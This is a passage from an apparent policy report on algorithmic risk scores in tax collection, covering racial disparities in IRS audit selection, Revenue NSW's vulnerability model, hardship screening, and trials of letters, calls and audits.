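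Random audits are the best remedy for the selection problem. The IRS's National Research Program draws a random sample of returns that over-represents some types, and auditors check almost every line. Since nobody picked these taxpayers for looking suspicious, analysts can reweight the results to estimate how common each kind of error is among all taxpayers, including those the agency seldom audits. Germany requires officials to examine some cases at random, which can serve the same purpose.

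These audits are expensive, and they trouble many people who did nothing wrong. Only about 2 percent of the returns audited for 2014 were in the programme. Even thorough auditors miss some income, particularly among the richest taxpayers. But the random sample let researchers investigate why the IRS was auditing Black taxpayers so much more often than others.

### How researchers measured the racial disparity

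Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits. The team included economists from the IRS and the Treasury. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. Let *b* be the probability that a taxpayer is Black, and let *Y* be 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it did not. The first method counts someone with a *b* of 0.7 as seven-tenths of a Black taxpayer and three-tenths of a non-Black one, and subtracts one weighted audit rate from the other:

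Σ*bY* / Σ*b* − Σ(1 − *b*)*Y* / Σ(1 − *b*)

The second method fits a straight line relating the audit rate to *b* and takes the slope, which is the predicted difference in audit rate between a *b* of 0 and a *b* of 1.

The first estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same *b*, because the weighting mixes the two groups. The second is too high if the audit rate rises with *b* even among people of the same race. This could happen if people with distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes and the IRS audits low earners more. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

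To test this, the researchers matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both conditions held in the matched data. The estimated probabilities were well calibrated overall but seemed slightly too low for people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit for low- and middle-income workers. Correcting for this barely changed the results.

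The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which is large given that the IRS audited only about 0.5 percent of all returns. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, and the IRS audited claimants more than most people, but that explained only part of the gap. Among claimants, it audited about 3.00 percent of Black taxpayers and 1.04 percent of others, by the lower estimate. A gap remained when Elzayn and colleagues compared people who had underreported similar amounts of tax. Software chose most of these audits without using race.

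### How the target changed who was flagged

The researchers suspected that the cause was partly what the IRS was trying to predict. A taxpayer can underpay by claiming too much in credits or by hiding income. Public documents described the main EITC selection system as a way to find people ineligible for refundable credits, so the system gave less weight to hidden income.

They tested this on the returns that claimed the EITC among nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained one model to predict the total tax underreported and another to predict only the credits overclaimed. They then ranked the returns by each prediction and selected the top 1.45 percent, about the share of EITC returns that the IRS audited. They also ranked the returns by the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance, to separate the effect of the choice of target from that of prediction errors.

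| How returns were chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the disparity. The two models selected different people, but both would have looked good to a manager, because about nine in ten of the returns each selected contained some underreporting.

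The reason was that the two groups tended to make different kinds of error. Auditors disallowed a claimed child or other dependant on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of others'. Elzayn and colleagues think one likely factor is that fewer Black parents are married, because the rules can stop someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child. Black taxpayers were underrepresented among the people who hid the most business income. Credits have a maximum value but hidden income does not, so a model that predicts total underreporting ranks those business owners first.

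Prediction errors widened the gap further, from 1.08 percentage points when taxpayers were ranked by true credit overclaims to 1.75 when they were ranked by predicted ones. Missing data may be one cause. The birth records that the IRS uses had no father's details for 54 percent of the children claimed by Black taxpayers and 37 percent of those claimed by others, so the IRS was less able to confirm from them that a Black father was the parent. When the researchers removed six influential features from their credit model, the gap fell substantially and the model performed about as well.

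These were simulations, and the IRS's own model is confidential. The evidence that its target mattered is still strong, because the researchers' credit model used much the same data and produced nearly the same disparity as the real audits. But auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, so auditing the same number of people under the new target would cost nearly ten times as much. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but in the short term the agency would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants.

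The choice of target is therefore a policy decision. A caseworker can't correct it one file at a time, because they never see the people a different target would have flagged.

### What the IRS has changed

Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, replied to Wyden in May 2023 that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates. He said the IRS did not use race to choose audits and never would, and was studying whether to target broader tax issues instead of EITC overclaims. By September, the IRS said its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It had adjusted how its scoring treated information about where children lived, and promised to cut audits of refundable credits and publish the results of two pilots.

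TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) found that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 in the 2024 fiscal year, down from 183,607 the year before. This drop should reduce the overall disparity, since these audits were its main source, but it does not necessarily make the ranking of EITC claimants fairer.

The IRS also replaced its old scoring model in 2024. In trials, the new model selected mostly different returns, and fewer of its audits ended without a change. But GAO found that a high share ended because taxpayers had not replied or had not sent enough evidence, which may partly explain the apparent improvement. The IRS had also been taking a fixed number of cases from some streams of returns, even though people who file early differ from those who file late. Treasury's Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration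 Subcommittee (2024) reported that the IRS now selects the most productive cases as they arrive.

Both pilots use machine learning. One began in August 2024 and looks for wrongly claimed business expenses on EITC returns. Its target is closer to the one that reversed the disparity in the study. The IRS expected preliminary results in June 2025. The other pilot is a possible replacement for the main selection system. The IRS planned to start it in the 2025 fiscal year and expected results about a year later.

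TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. Officials said that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, but the inspectors could not tell how the agency would measure this. All six of GAO's 2024 recommendations, including one to review whether the child support and birth records were reliable, were still open after the IRS reported on its progress in January 2025.

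### What should accompany every score

Caseworkers cannot work any of this out from a number or a red label. The agency should show them, next to each score:

- what the model predicts, in plain words, such as "may have claimed a child who lives elsewhere";
- how many of the last 100 taxpayers with similar scores turned out to be wrong, with those who never replied counted separately;
- how far the score is above the threshold, and whether the agency set that threshold by risk or by how many staff it had;
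- the main facts that raised the score, with the source and date of each;
- any group for which the model is known to be less reliable, if this taxpayer may belong to it;
- the date of the score, and any letter, call or change of circumstances that the model did not take into account.

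## Finding out a taxpayer's circumstances before acting

A caseworker who knows how reliable a flag is may still not know that the taxpayer is in hospital, has just lost a husband or cannot read the letters. An agency can learn this from the taxpayer, a caseworker's questions, an adviser, records or a model's prediction. Each source misses different people, so an agency that relies on only one will keep missing the same people.

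| How the agency learns | What it costs | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The taxpayer says so | Little for the agency, but time, embarrassment and often proof for the taxpayer | People who are ashamed, afraid, too ill, or unaware that it would help |
| A caseworker asks | Staff time on every case | People who don't answer or can't speak freely |
| An adviser reports it | Funding for advisers, and checks on their authority to act | People with no adviser |
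| Records show it | Data-sharing agreements and some loss of privacy | People whose trouble is recent or leaves no record |
| A model predicts it | Building and testing the model, and some loss of privacy | People unlike those the agency has helped before |

### Waiting to be told, and asking

Waiting for taxpayers to speak up is the cheapest method for the agency. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS, publishes a yearly list of proposals to Congress called the *Purple Book*. According to the 2024 edition, US law lets the IRS collect a debt without considering the person's finances and leaves it to the taxpayer to raise hardship. In the 2021 edition, the service argued that a family should not need to know the IRS's procedural rules to keep enough to live on.

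Many people never come forward. The Australian Taxation Office's *Our Vulnerability Framework* (2025) gives stigma, distrust and past experience as reasons, and adds that people may not recognise their own vulnerability. In 2018–19 Revenue NSW issued garnishee orders against 237,548 people and received 557 requests for a refund, according to the appendices to the NSW Ombudsman's report. Many of those orders recovered no money, and some people who lost money could afford it, but the number of requests is still a poor guide to how many people were in hardship.

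Asking works better if staff know what to ask. The Audit Office of NSW, in *Revenue NSW's administration of hardship assistance* (2025), found that staff understood the difficulties people faced but had no guidance on which questions to ask. In one case, an assessor wrote to an applicant for payslips and statements for every savings, investment and superannuation account, then closed the case when the applicant did not reply, even to a reminder. When the person applied again and did not answer the same request, the assessor closed the case again. The procedure allowed 28 days for evidence but did not prompt the assessor to try an interpreter or one of the advocates who work with the agency. Someone who applies twice but never sends the papers may be unable to cope with paperwork, which would be a reason to phone.

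### Advisers and records

An adviser can spare the taxpayer from explaining a painful situation to the agency that is collecting the debt. Under an agreement signed in 2021, Revenue NSW accepts assessments by legal aid bodies and community legal centres that recommend writing off less than $5,000. It wrote off 6,594 fines this way between 2020–21 and 2024–25. In Britain, HMRC gives voluntary organisations about £1.5 million a year to help people who need extra support, according to its *Understanding customers who receive support through VCS organisations*. But advisers are scarce, and Revenue NSW staff told the auditors that advocates were often short of time.

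LITRG, a British group that gives tax guidance to people on low incomes, explains that friends and relatives can also act for someone, though they may have to sign a form first. The form slows down a daughter helping her father after a stroke, but it also gives some protection to a woman whose husband wants to run her tax affairs against her will. A caseworker who suspects this kind of control should speak to the taxpayer alone.

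Records capture formal events well. Revenue NSW gets data from the state's prisons service and from the NSW Trustee and Guardian, which manages money for people who can't do it themselves. However, the Audit Office of NSW found gaps in the demographic information, partly because staff had typed some facts into notes that the system left out of its output. The agency may have no record of a recent bereavement, and it usually has none of abuse.

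Collecting more data would fill some of these gaps but reduce taxpayers' privacy. If a woman has moved to escape a violent partner, each extra system that holds her new address is another place it could leak from. An agency should therefore collect a fact only if it could change what a caseworker does. For example, a caseworker rarely needs to know a taxpayer's diagnosis to decide whether to postpone a garnishee order.

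### How Revenue NSW predicts vulnerability

Revenue NSW also intended its model for keeping vulnerable people off the nightly lists of garnishee orders to save the agency work. It had found that orders against them were less likely to succeed and more likely to lead to refund requests, which took staff time.

Revenue NSW had about 4 million customer records and knew of about 60,000 vulnerable people. According to the NSW Ombudsman, the agency said its staff had earlier judged these 60,000 eligible for a refund. An algorithm compared their records with others to find features that the 60,000 tended to share. It then scored each debtor's likelihood of being vulnerable from 0 to 100 percent.

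A later version used 26 variables. Some describe the debt, including its size, the number of fines, and any broken payment plans. Others describe the person, including age, time in prison, benefits, property, and whether the address is in public housing. The model also counts how often the person has phoned about debt, how often an advocate has called for them, and how often the sheriff visited and found nothing worth seizing. None directly records illness, bereavement, abuse, or language.

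The system excludes anyone who scores above 35 percent from automated garnishee orders. One statement of facts in the Ombudsman's appendices gives the cut-off as 85 percent, but the forms officials used in 2021 and 2022 both had 35 percent. The person still owes the debt, and the agency's Hardship Team may contact them to discuss other ways of dealing with it. In November 2018 the model kept about 2,800 people, who together owed up to $27 million, off the lists.

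Revenue NSW adopted the model without announcing it publicly or changing any published policy. The score has since gained another use, in decisions about whether to write off debts that are uneconomic to pursue. For these decisions, the agency's November 2024 rules give a score above 35 percent as an example of vulnerability. An error in the score can therefore affect more than one decision.

### What the training labels miss

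The model used the 60,000 people as examples of vulnerability, so the way staff found them limits what it could learn. Revenue NSW received fewer than 5,900 refund requests between 2012–13 and 2017–18. Either staff identified most of the 60,000 without a refund request, or the description of them as people judged eligible for refunds is imprecise.

In either case, the labels depend on staff having noticed the person. Someone with severe depression who never opened a letter or rang the agency would probably be among the other 4 million, labelled as not vulnerable. If the algorithm gave that person a low score, a test against the same labels would count the score as correct. The number of phone calls may make this worse. If the algorithm learned that vulnerable people call often, because those were the ones staff knew about, it would give lower scores to people who don't call.

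Staff judgements were also inconsistent. By mid-2014 the NSW Ombudsman was urging Revenue NSW to accept financial hardship as a ground for a refund, which its policy did not then allow. Some people who complained of hardship told the Ombudsman that staff had suggested they borrow from their families. If staff turned such people away without recording them as vulnerable, the model would have learned to treat similar people the same way.

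The agency also had no single definition of vulnerability. Acute economic hardship alone makes someone vulnerable under the state's debt recovery guidelines, but not under the agency's rules for payment plans. The statutory list that Revenue NSW used for garnishee orders covers mental illness, cognitive impairment, homelessness, serious addiction and acute economic hardship. A recently widowed man with a steady income and little English might fit none of these categories.

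### The fall in reported accuracy

Revenue NSW reported that the model was 96 percent accurate in 2018 and 97 percent in July 2021. By April 2025 accuracy had fallen to 83 percent, meaning the model was wrong about 17 in every 100 people. The Audit Office of NSW could not judge whether this was acceptable to Revenue NSW, because the agency had never documented an accuracy target. The agency's tests also did not compare the model's predictions with assessments by its own staff or partner agencies.

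The auditors did not say what caused the fall. Revenue NSW had expanded the list of variables in 2022, and living costs had risen, so the signs of hardship may have changed. The auditors recommended that, by October 2026, the department responsible for Revenue NSW document the accuracy it expects and update the risk assessment for each tool.

The early figures were also less impressive than they sound. Revenue NSW calculated the 96 percent with a cut-off of 51 percent, so it does not apply to the 35 percent rule that decides who is excluded. The Ombudsman's report refers to a test on 250,000 customers, while the appendices refer to training on 250,000 files. If these were the same people, the result would overstate the model's performance, because an algorithm usually does better on cases it was trained on.

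How good 96 percent accuracy is also depends on the mix of cases. If the 250,000 included all 60,000 known vulnerable people, a model that labelled nobody vulnerable would have been 76 percent accurate, and 96 percent would be a large improvement. If they had the same mix as the full 4 million records, that model would have been 98.5 percent accurate.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose an agency has a list of 10,000 debtors, of whom 1,500 are vulnerable. It tries two models, and also considers using no model and treating everyone as not vulnerable.

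| | Model A | Model B | Call nobody vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people found | 1,200 | 300 | 0 |
| Vulnerable people missed | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Others wrongly excluded | 1,400 | 500 | 0 |
| Others correctly left on the list | 7,100 | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 83% | 85% |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but Model A protects four times as many vulnerable people, and the most accurate option protects none. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whether the agency takes a sick person's rent money or makes an unnecessary phone call to someone who could have paid.

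Model A excludes 2,600 people and Model B excludes 800, so Model A gives the hardship team 1,800 more people to contact. Of those, 900 are vulnerable, so most agencies should be willing to make the extra calls.

The cut-off reflects a similar trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that a debtor is vulnerable, *h* the harm of taking money from a vulnerable person, and *c* the loss from excluding someone who isn't vulnerable. Excluding the debtor is better when *ph* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *p* is above *c* / (*c* + *h*). If the scores are calibrated, a cut-off of 35 percent implies that the harm is just under twice the loss. An agency that thought the harm was nine times the loss would use 10 percent. Since excluded people still owe the money and the agency can still contact them, 35 percent looks rather high.

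Revenue NSW's 83 percent is compatible with a model like A or one like B. To find out which its model resembles, the agency could phone a random sample of the people the model left on the list, before taking their money. With 200 calls, it would expect to find about 8 vulnerable people if the model resembled A and about 26 if it resembled B. Some people would not answer or would not say, so the true numbers would be higher. The calls would also find some of the silent people whom the training labels missed.

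### What HMRC and the Australian Taxation Office do

HMRC has a specialist team for people who need extra support. Its guidance lists reasons for using the team, including mental health conditions, hospital treatment, domestic abuse and being unable to afford essentials. HMRC says people can ask for a phone or video appointment when they call a helpline, or use a webchat. LITRG says the team may also help people who are bereaved, or who can no longer manage a problem and don't know where to get help.

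This covers many more circumstances than the NSW list, but it depends heavily on the taxpayer asking for help. According to the page for HMRC's *Extra Support Team*, people must check that they qualify before using the webchat. Under an earlier version of the guidance, people might have to prove why they needed more time, though someone else could ask on behalf of a person in hospital. HMRC said in a 2019 briefing that it also trained its call-centre advisers to identify people who need extra help, but advisers can do this only for people who call.

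The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) published its framework on vulnerability in October 2025. It defines vulnerability broadly, as an increased risk of harm, exploitation, exclusion or isolation, and describes it as "not a checklist or label". The ATO acknowledges that vulnerable people who fail to comply are often facing barriers rather than unwilling. The framework sets out principles, and practical tools are to come later. It commits the agency to training staff and to sharing information only when this is lawful and ethical and may reduce harm or help the agency give support. It contains no guidance for caseworkers on finding vulnerable people who have not made contact.

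### The American case for screening debtors

The Taxpayer Advocate Service wants the IRS to look for hardship before people agree to payments they can't afford. The most common payment plan, the "streamlined" instalment agreement, requires no analysis of the person's finances. In *TAS Act Would Require the IRS to Proactively Notify Taxpayers at Risk* (2025), the service estimated that about 36 percent of people who entered these plans through the IRS's automated collection system in fiscal year 2024 were at risk of being unable to pay basic living expenses.

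The service has built an algorithm that compares a person's income from earlier years with the IRS's published allowances for living expenses. It needs no examples of people whom staff have already helped, so it can find a poor person who has never called. A caseworker can also explain it in a sentence. However, it finds only low income. Last year's figures would not show that someone lost their job in March, and average expenses would not include an unusually large medical bill. The result also depends on the allowances chosen. An estimate for 2018 included the cost of owning two vehicles for married couples filing together, while a later study included only one.

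In 2020 the service tested the algorithm on applications for which the IRS had to analyse the person's finances, and its results matched the IRS's conclusions 82 percent of the time. A 2018 evaluation found 95 percent agreement after leaving out cases with no financial information in the file. Like Revenue NSW's figures, these do not show how many people in hardship the algorithm missed. The people tested may also differ from those who take out streamlined plans.

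According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #15*, the IRS objected that the allowances are averages and that a particular taxpayer may spend more or less. Under the Taxpayer Advocate Service's proposal, a match would only prompt the IRS to tell the person about other options and look at their finances. The objection would be strong if the formula decided who gets relief. The *2022 Purple Book* (2022) proposed a "low-income" marker on taxpayers' accounts but warned against using averages to close cases automatically.

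The law already requires the IRS to release a levy (a seizure of money or property) that leaves someone unable to pay reasonable basic living expenses (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2019). Screening would apply much the same test before the seizure. Two senators included a version of this idea in a draft bill in January 2025, and a year later the *Purple Book* (2026) still recommended an automated formula to Congress.

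### A minimum inquiry before an adverse action

An agency can use a formula to look for poverty and a model to look for less obvious patterns, but someone still has to check what they missed. Before an adverse action, a caseworker should:

1. Read anything the taxpayer or their adviser has already sent, including notes of phone calls, and look for unanswered requests for help.
2. Check that the letters went to a current address and that none came back.
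3. Check the records for a death, a guardian, prison, a natural disaster, benefits, and income below basic living costs.
4. Try to reach the person in two different ways, on different days, with an interpreter if the file suggests one. If an adviser has authority to act, contact the adviser too.
5. If the person answers, ask whether it is safe to talk, and then ask the questions below.
6. Write down what the inquiry found, or which attempts failed.

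Four questions are enough for most calls:

- Is anything making it hard for you to deal with this at the moment?
- If we took this amount next week, what would you be unable to pay?
- Is there someone you would like us to speak to instead?
- What is the safest and easiest way to contact you?

The caseworker should ask about effects and practical needs, so a person can answer without naming an illness or describing abuse. The caseworker should ask for proof only if the answer would change the decision, and should accept whatever proof the person can easily get. If nobody answers, the caseworker should record "could not reach" rather than "no hardship".

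The inquiry might take 20 minutes. For the 237,548 people against whom Revenue NSW issued orders in 2018–19, that would be about 79,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 full-time staff. This is a lot for a method that brought in about $11.5 million the following year. Software could do much of the second and third steps, and the agency could reserve calls for larger debts or for people it has little information about. It would need to leave everyone it doesn't call enough money to live on, as the minimum balance does. Twenty minutes adds little to the work of a field audit or a large penalty.

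### Recording what the agency learns, and when to ask again

A caseworker should record how the circumstance affects the taxpayer's dealings with the agency, who reported it and when. A note such as "Cannot manage letters until June, phone her sister" is more useful than "depression" and reveals less. If the caseworker has to see a bank statement, a note that they saw it is usually enough, unless the law requires a copy. The taxpayer should be able to see and correct the note.

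Circumstances change, so each note needs a date for asking again. The periods in this table are suggestions.

| Circumstance | What to record | When to ask again |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | Who can act, and the expected date of discharge | A month after discharge |
| Bereavement | What the person can't deal with for now | After three to six months |
| Job loss | What the person can afford at present | After three months, or when they find work |
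| Abuse | A safe way to make contact, visible to as few staff as possible | When the person chooses, by the safe method only |
| Permanent disability | The help the person needs | Once a year, without asking for new proof |
| Model's prediction | The score and its date, marked "not confirmed" | At the next adverse action, or after three months |

When a note expires, the caseworker should ask the person about their circumstances again before acting. For example, if a note about a bereavement expires after six months, the software should not automatically put the person back on the garnishee list. If the person agrees, the audit team should pass the note to the collection team so that the person doesn't have to explain everything twice.

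The agency should also keep these notes out of the models that calculate risk scores. Illness can make people file late, so an algorithm might learn to treat a record of illness as a sign of non-compliance. People would then be more likely to face an audit because they had asked for help, and advisers would soon tell their clients not to disclose their circumstances.

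## Choosing the action and when to take it

After reading the score and learning the taxpayer's circumstances, a caseworker still has to choose an action and a date. The agency does better to estimate how much difference each action would make, then subtract its cost and the harm it might do, than to start with the highest score and use the strongest action the law allows. Some high-risk taxpayers will not pay whatever the agency does, some will pay anyway, and some can pay only by missing the rent.

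### Measuring what an action changes

A score for non-payment predicts what a taxpayer will do. The treatment effect is how much an action would alter that. Let *Y*(1) be 1 if a taxpayer would pay after a phone call and 0 if not, and let *Y*(0) be the same thing without the call. The effect of the call on that taxpayer is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Nobody can observe it, because the agency either calls the person or doesn't. What the agency can estimate is the average effect among people who share certain features *x*, such as the size and age of the debt:

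τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*]

Here E means the average, and the part after the bar limits it to people with those features.

The most reliable way to estimate τ is a randomised trial. Suppose 1,000 debtors have similar debts and histories, and the agency picks 500 of them at random to call. If 250 of those pay within two months, against 100 of the 500 it didn't call, the call raised the chance of payment from 20 to 50 percent, or by 30 percentage points. Since chance decided who got a call, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including things nobody recorded. The margin of error is about 6 points either way, but it would be about 18 with 50 people in each group.

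Ordinary records are a poor way to tell whether phoning taxpayers works, because agencies tend to phone the people they are most worried about. Those people may pay less often than people who weren't called, even if the calls helped.

### A choice between two debtors

Suppose two taxpayers, A and B, each owe $2,000, and A has the higher risk score. A phone call costs the agency $30. It would raise A's chance of paying by 5 percentage points, because A has already ignored several calls, and B's by 30 percentage points, because B mostly needs a reminder.

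The agency could also enforce the debt against A, for example with a garnishee order. Enforcement would bring in $800 more on average and cost $20, but it has a one-in-four chance of pushing A into hardship, a harm the agency values at $4,000. For $15, the agency could first find out reliably whether A is at risk of hardship, and enforce only if A is not.

| Action | Expected extra payment | Expected cost | Expected harm | Net value |
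|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | $100 | $30 | $0 | $70 |
| Phone B | $600 | $30 | $0 | $570 |
| Enforce against A without checking | $800 | $20 | $1,000 | −$220 |
| Check first, and enforce only if A is not at risk | $600 | $30 | $0 | $570 |

In the last row, the agency spends $15 on the check every time but enforces in only three cases out of four. Since its next best option for A is a phone call worth $70, the check would be worth making at any cost up to $515. Even if the check missed one in five people who were at risk, the net value would fall only to $409, still far better than enforcing without a check.

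The table counts every extra dollar collected as a gain, which is right only if the taxpayer owes it. If A's debt came from an audit that A never answered, the agency should reduce the $800 by the chance that the audit was wrong. It should also check whether A would have paid the same money later anyway.

There are two reasons not to always follow these sums. If the agency phones everyone like B and leaves everyone like A alone, people will eventually notice that ignoring the agency works. A trial that compares individuals does not measure this effect on others, so the agency needs some enforcement against stubborn non-payers who can afford to pay, even where the return on each case is poor. A large treatment effect can also hide harm. For example, B may pay promptly after the call because B was frightened and borrowed the money from a sister.

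### Who sets the value of harm

The decision in A's case depends on the $4,000 value placed on hardship, which no model can supply. If hardship were valued at less than $3,120, enforcing without a check would show a gain. An agency that routinely enforces against people like A therefore implicitly values hardship at less than $3,120, even if it never states a figure.

The head of the agency or a minister should probably set the figure, after hearing from debt advisers and people who have been through enforcement. Whoever sets it should publish it so that auditors and the legislature can dispute it. Collection managers should not set it alone, since their superiors judge them on the money they bring in. If each caseworker sets it, A's treatment depends on who happens to open the file. Some components have prices, such as a late-rent fee, an emergency loan or a night in temporary housing, but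 others, such as fear and missed medicine, are much harder to price.

Putting a price on harm also has a flaw when debts are large. If enforcement would bring in $50,000, a harm priced at $4,000 can never outweigh it, however poor the debtor is. So the agency also needs fixed limits, such as leaving everyone enough for basic living costs. Within those limits, the agency can use the price to choose between lawful actions.

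### Choosing people by how they respond

An agency could use machine learning to predict treatment effects instead of risk. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tested this on more than 53,000 students at community colleges in New York, who had to renew their financial aid applications by 30 June. In 2017, a random half of 25,167 students got extra texts and emails. The messages raised the share who applied on time from 37 to 43 percent, and from 38 to 50 percent in a second trial in 2018.

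The researchers then used a method called a causal forest on the trial data. It builds 3,000 decision trees, each of which splits the students into groups so that the effect of the reminders differs as much as possible between groups. To estimate the effect for a new student, it compares treated and untreated students who often landed in the same groups as that student. Athey and colleagues always tested the estimates on students whose data the method had not used.

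If the university could have sent reminders to only half the students in 2017, choosing them at random would have achieved half the total benefit. Choosing them by the causal forest's estimates would have achieved about 68 percent, and using a simpler model about 75 percent. Choosing the students least likely to apply, which is equivalent to starting with the highest risk scores, did very poorly. The best results came from putting students with a middling chance of applying first and those with the lowest chance last.

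The simpler model explains this by assuming that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same amount. If it multiplies them by 1.65, a student with a 50 percent chance of applying rises to about 62 percent, but one with a 5 percent chance rises only to 8 percent. A text message is a small push, which helps someone who has almost decided to act but does little for someone with a serious obstacle.

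Tax debtors may not behave like students, so an agency would need its own trial before adopting this order. It should also treat the individual estimates with caution, because the causal forest was better at ranking students than at predicting the size of the effect. A caseworker who sees "30 points" next to a name should read it as "likely to respond". Knowing whether a student had dropped out was almost as informative as the model, since reminders worked less well on those who had. An agency may likewise find that a single fact, such as whether a business is still trading, explains much of the difference in how debtors respond.

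### What trials of letters found

Reminder letters prompt people to pay, though the effect is much larger for some than for others. *Nudging Businesses to Pay Their Taxes* (Gillitzer and Sinning, 2018) reports a trial with the Australian Taxation Office on 4,787 overdue business debts. The businesses had paid reliably for three years but missed a deadline in May 2017. Those that got a letter settled about three-quarters of their debts within 52 days, while those that got none settled just over half. A letter raised the chance of payment by about 24 percentage points and cost AUS$1.25.

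The letter raised the payment rate for debts under AUS$7,500 by about 28 percentage points but had no detectable effect on larger debts. Businesses with larger debts paid about as often without a letter as those with smaller debts did with one, so most of the large debtors had probably not forgotten to pay. For those that still hadn't paid, a call to ask what was wrong would be more useful than a second identical letter.

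The wording matters too, though usually less than whether a letter arrives. The OECD's *Behavioural Insights and Public Policy* (2017), a collection of cases from governments, describes a 2012 British trial on 200,000 people who had declared their income but not paid. The most effective of five new letters told people that nine in ten paid on time and that they were in the small minority who had not. It raised the number who paid within 23 days by 5.1 percent compared with the usual letter, while a simpler version raised it by 1.3 percent. Ontario's government changed its letter to employers with overdue payroll-tax returns by adding instructions on where, how and when to file. The share who filed within a month rose from 45.7 to 49.9 percent in 2014, and from 46.9 to 53.0 percent when the government repeated the trial with the next year's late filers. The Ontario letter worked without pressuring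 people, so it is a good default when the agency doesn't know their circumstances.

Threats can do more than offers of help, depending on what the agency wants. In an experiment with small businesses in Indonesia, *Location Matters* (2025) compared messages about enforcement, how to comply, and what taxes pay for. The enforcement and how-to-comply messages each raised filing by 23 to 24 percentage points, and the message about what taxes pay for raised it by 9. But the enforcement message raised the share of returns reporting some tax by about 40 points, compared with 8 to 12 for the other two. An agency that counted only returns would therefore have judged the how-to-comply message as good as the threat. If it counted only money, it would prefer the threat but wouldn't learn whether the people who paid could afford to.

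### Calls, and training the people who make them

A phone call costs more than a letter, but it lets the caseworker ask why the person hasn't paid. Dimitrov, Hristova and Vlaev (2026), in *Behavioural Insights in Action*, summarise a field experiment by Colombia's tax agency in which replacing letters with scripted calls raised payment by 25 percentage points, to about five times the earlier level.

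How the caller behaves may also matter. A claim that training debt collectors improves results comes from New Zealand's Inland Revenue, and the public account is a short case study in the OECD collection. From 2012 to 2013, the department trained some of its collection teams in techniques adapted from cognitive behavioural therapy, which tries to change what people do about a problem by changing how they think about it. It compared their calls with those of untrained teams, using random samples of people who owed tax or student loans. The trained teams had a 7 to 10 percent better "debt outcome", and their calls were 1 minute and 27 seconds shorter. Managers then asked for the whole collections division to be trained.

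The case study cites no report by Inland Revenue. It also does not give the number of debtors or callers, define "debt outcome" or explain how the department chose which teams to train. If managers picked their keenest teams, some of the improvement may have come from the teams' keenness rather than the training. The shorter calls are encouraging, but a call can also be short because the debtor agreed to instalments they couldn't keep up. The result justifies another trial that follows the payment plans for a year.

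Bulgaria's revenue agency tried something similar in November 2024. Dimitrov and colleagues listened to more than 500 recorded calls, then gave all 42 call-centre agents two days of training in empathy, negotiation and persuasion, followed by a new script. The total collected over the next three months was about 20 percent higher, at a time of year when collections usually fall. Every agent took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and the training and script were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated. The persuasion techniques included stressing the consequences of inaction and asking for a pledge to pay. These could put too much pressure on someone who is ill or confused, so agents need to ask about a taxpayer's circumstances before asking for a pledge.

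### Audits by post and in person

An audit changes the tax on the return the auditor checks and what the taxpayer reports later. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, studied the effect on later reporting among about 380,000 self-employed Americans. The IRS had audited the 2014 returns of some 3,000 of them face to face and almost 14,000 by post. The researchers reweighted the unaudited taxpayers to match the audited ones on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's risk score, and compared how the two groups' reported tax changed.

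They separated early audits, which began before the taxpayer filed the next year's return, from late ones.

| Type of audit | Change in tax reported afterwards |
|---|---|
| Face to face, early | Up 42 percent over two years |
| Face to face, late | Up 21 percent |
| By post, early | Down 3 percent in the first year and 6 percent in the second |
| By post, late | Up 26 percent in the first year |

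An average postal audit costs the IRS $564 and an average face-to-face one $6,418, which makes postal audits attractive. By 2023 they made up about 85 percent of individual audits. But people reported slightly less tax after early postal audits, which are about half of all postal audits. Many people may not take a postal audit seriously or even recognise it as an audit. In a survey of people the IRS had audited by post, most said they had not been audited.

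This was not a randomised trial, and matching can't remove differences that aren't in the records. But the pattern recurred for returns from 2010 to 2013, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

A postal audit can do more damage to people on low incomes. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) examined about 510,000 audits of people who had claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. Selection depended partly on factors unrelated to the risk score, such as how many returns arrived that week, so the researchers could compare these people with about 980,000 others who had similar scores but were not audited.

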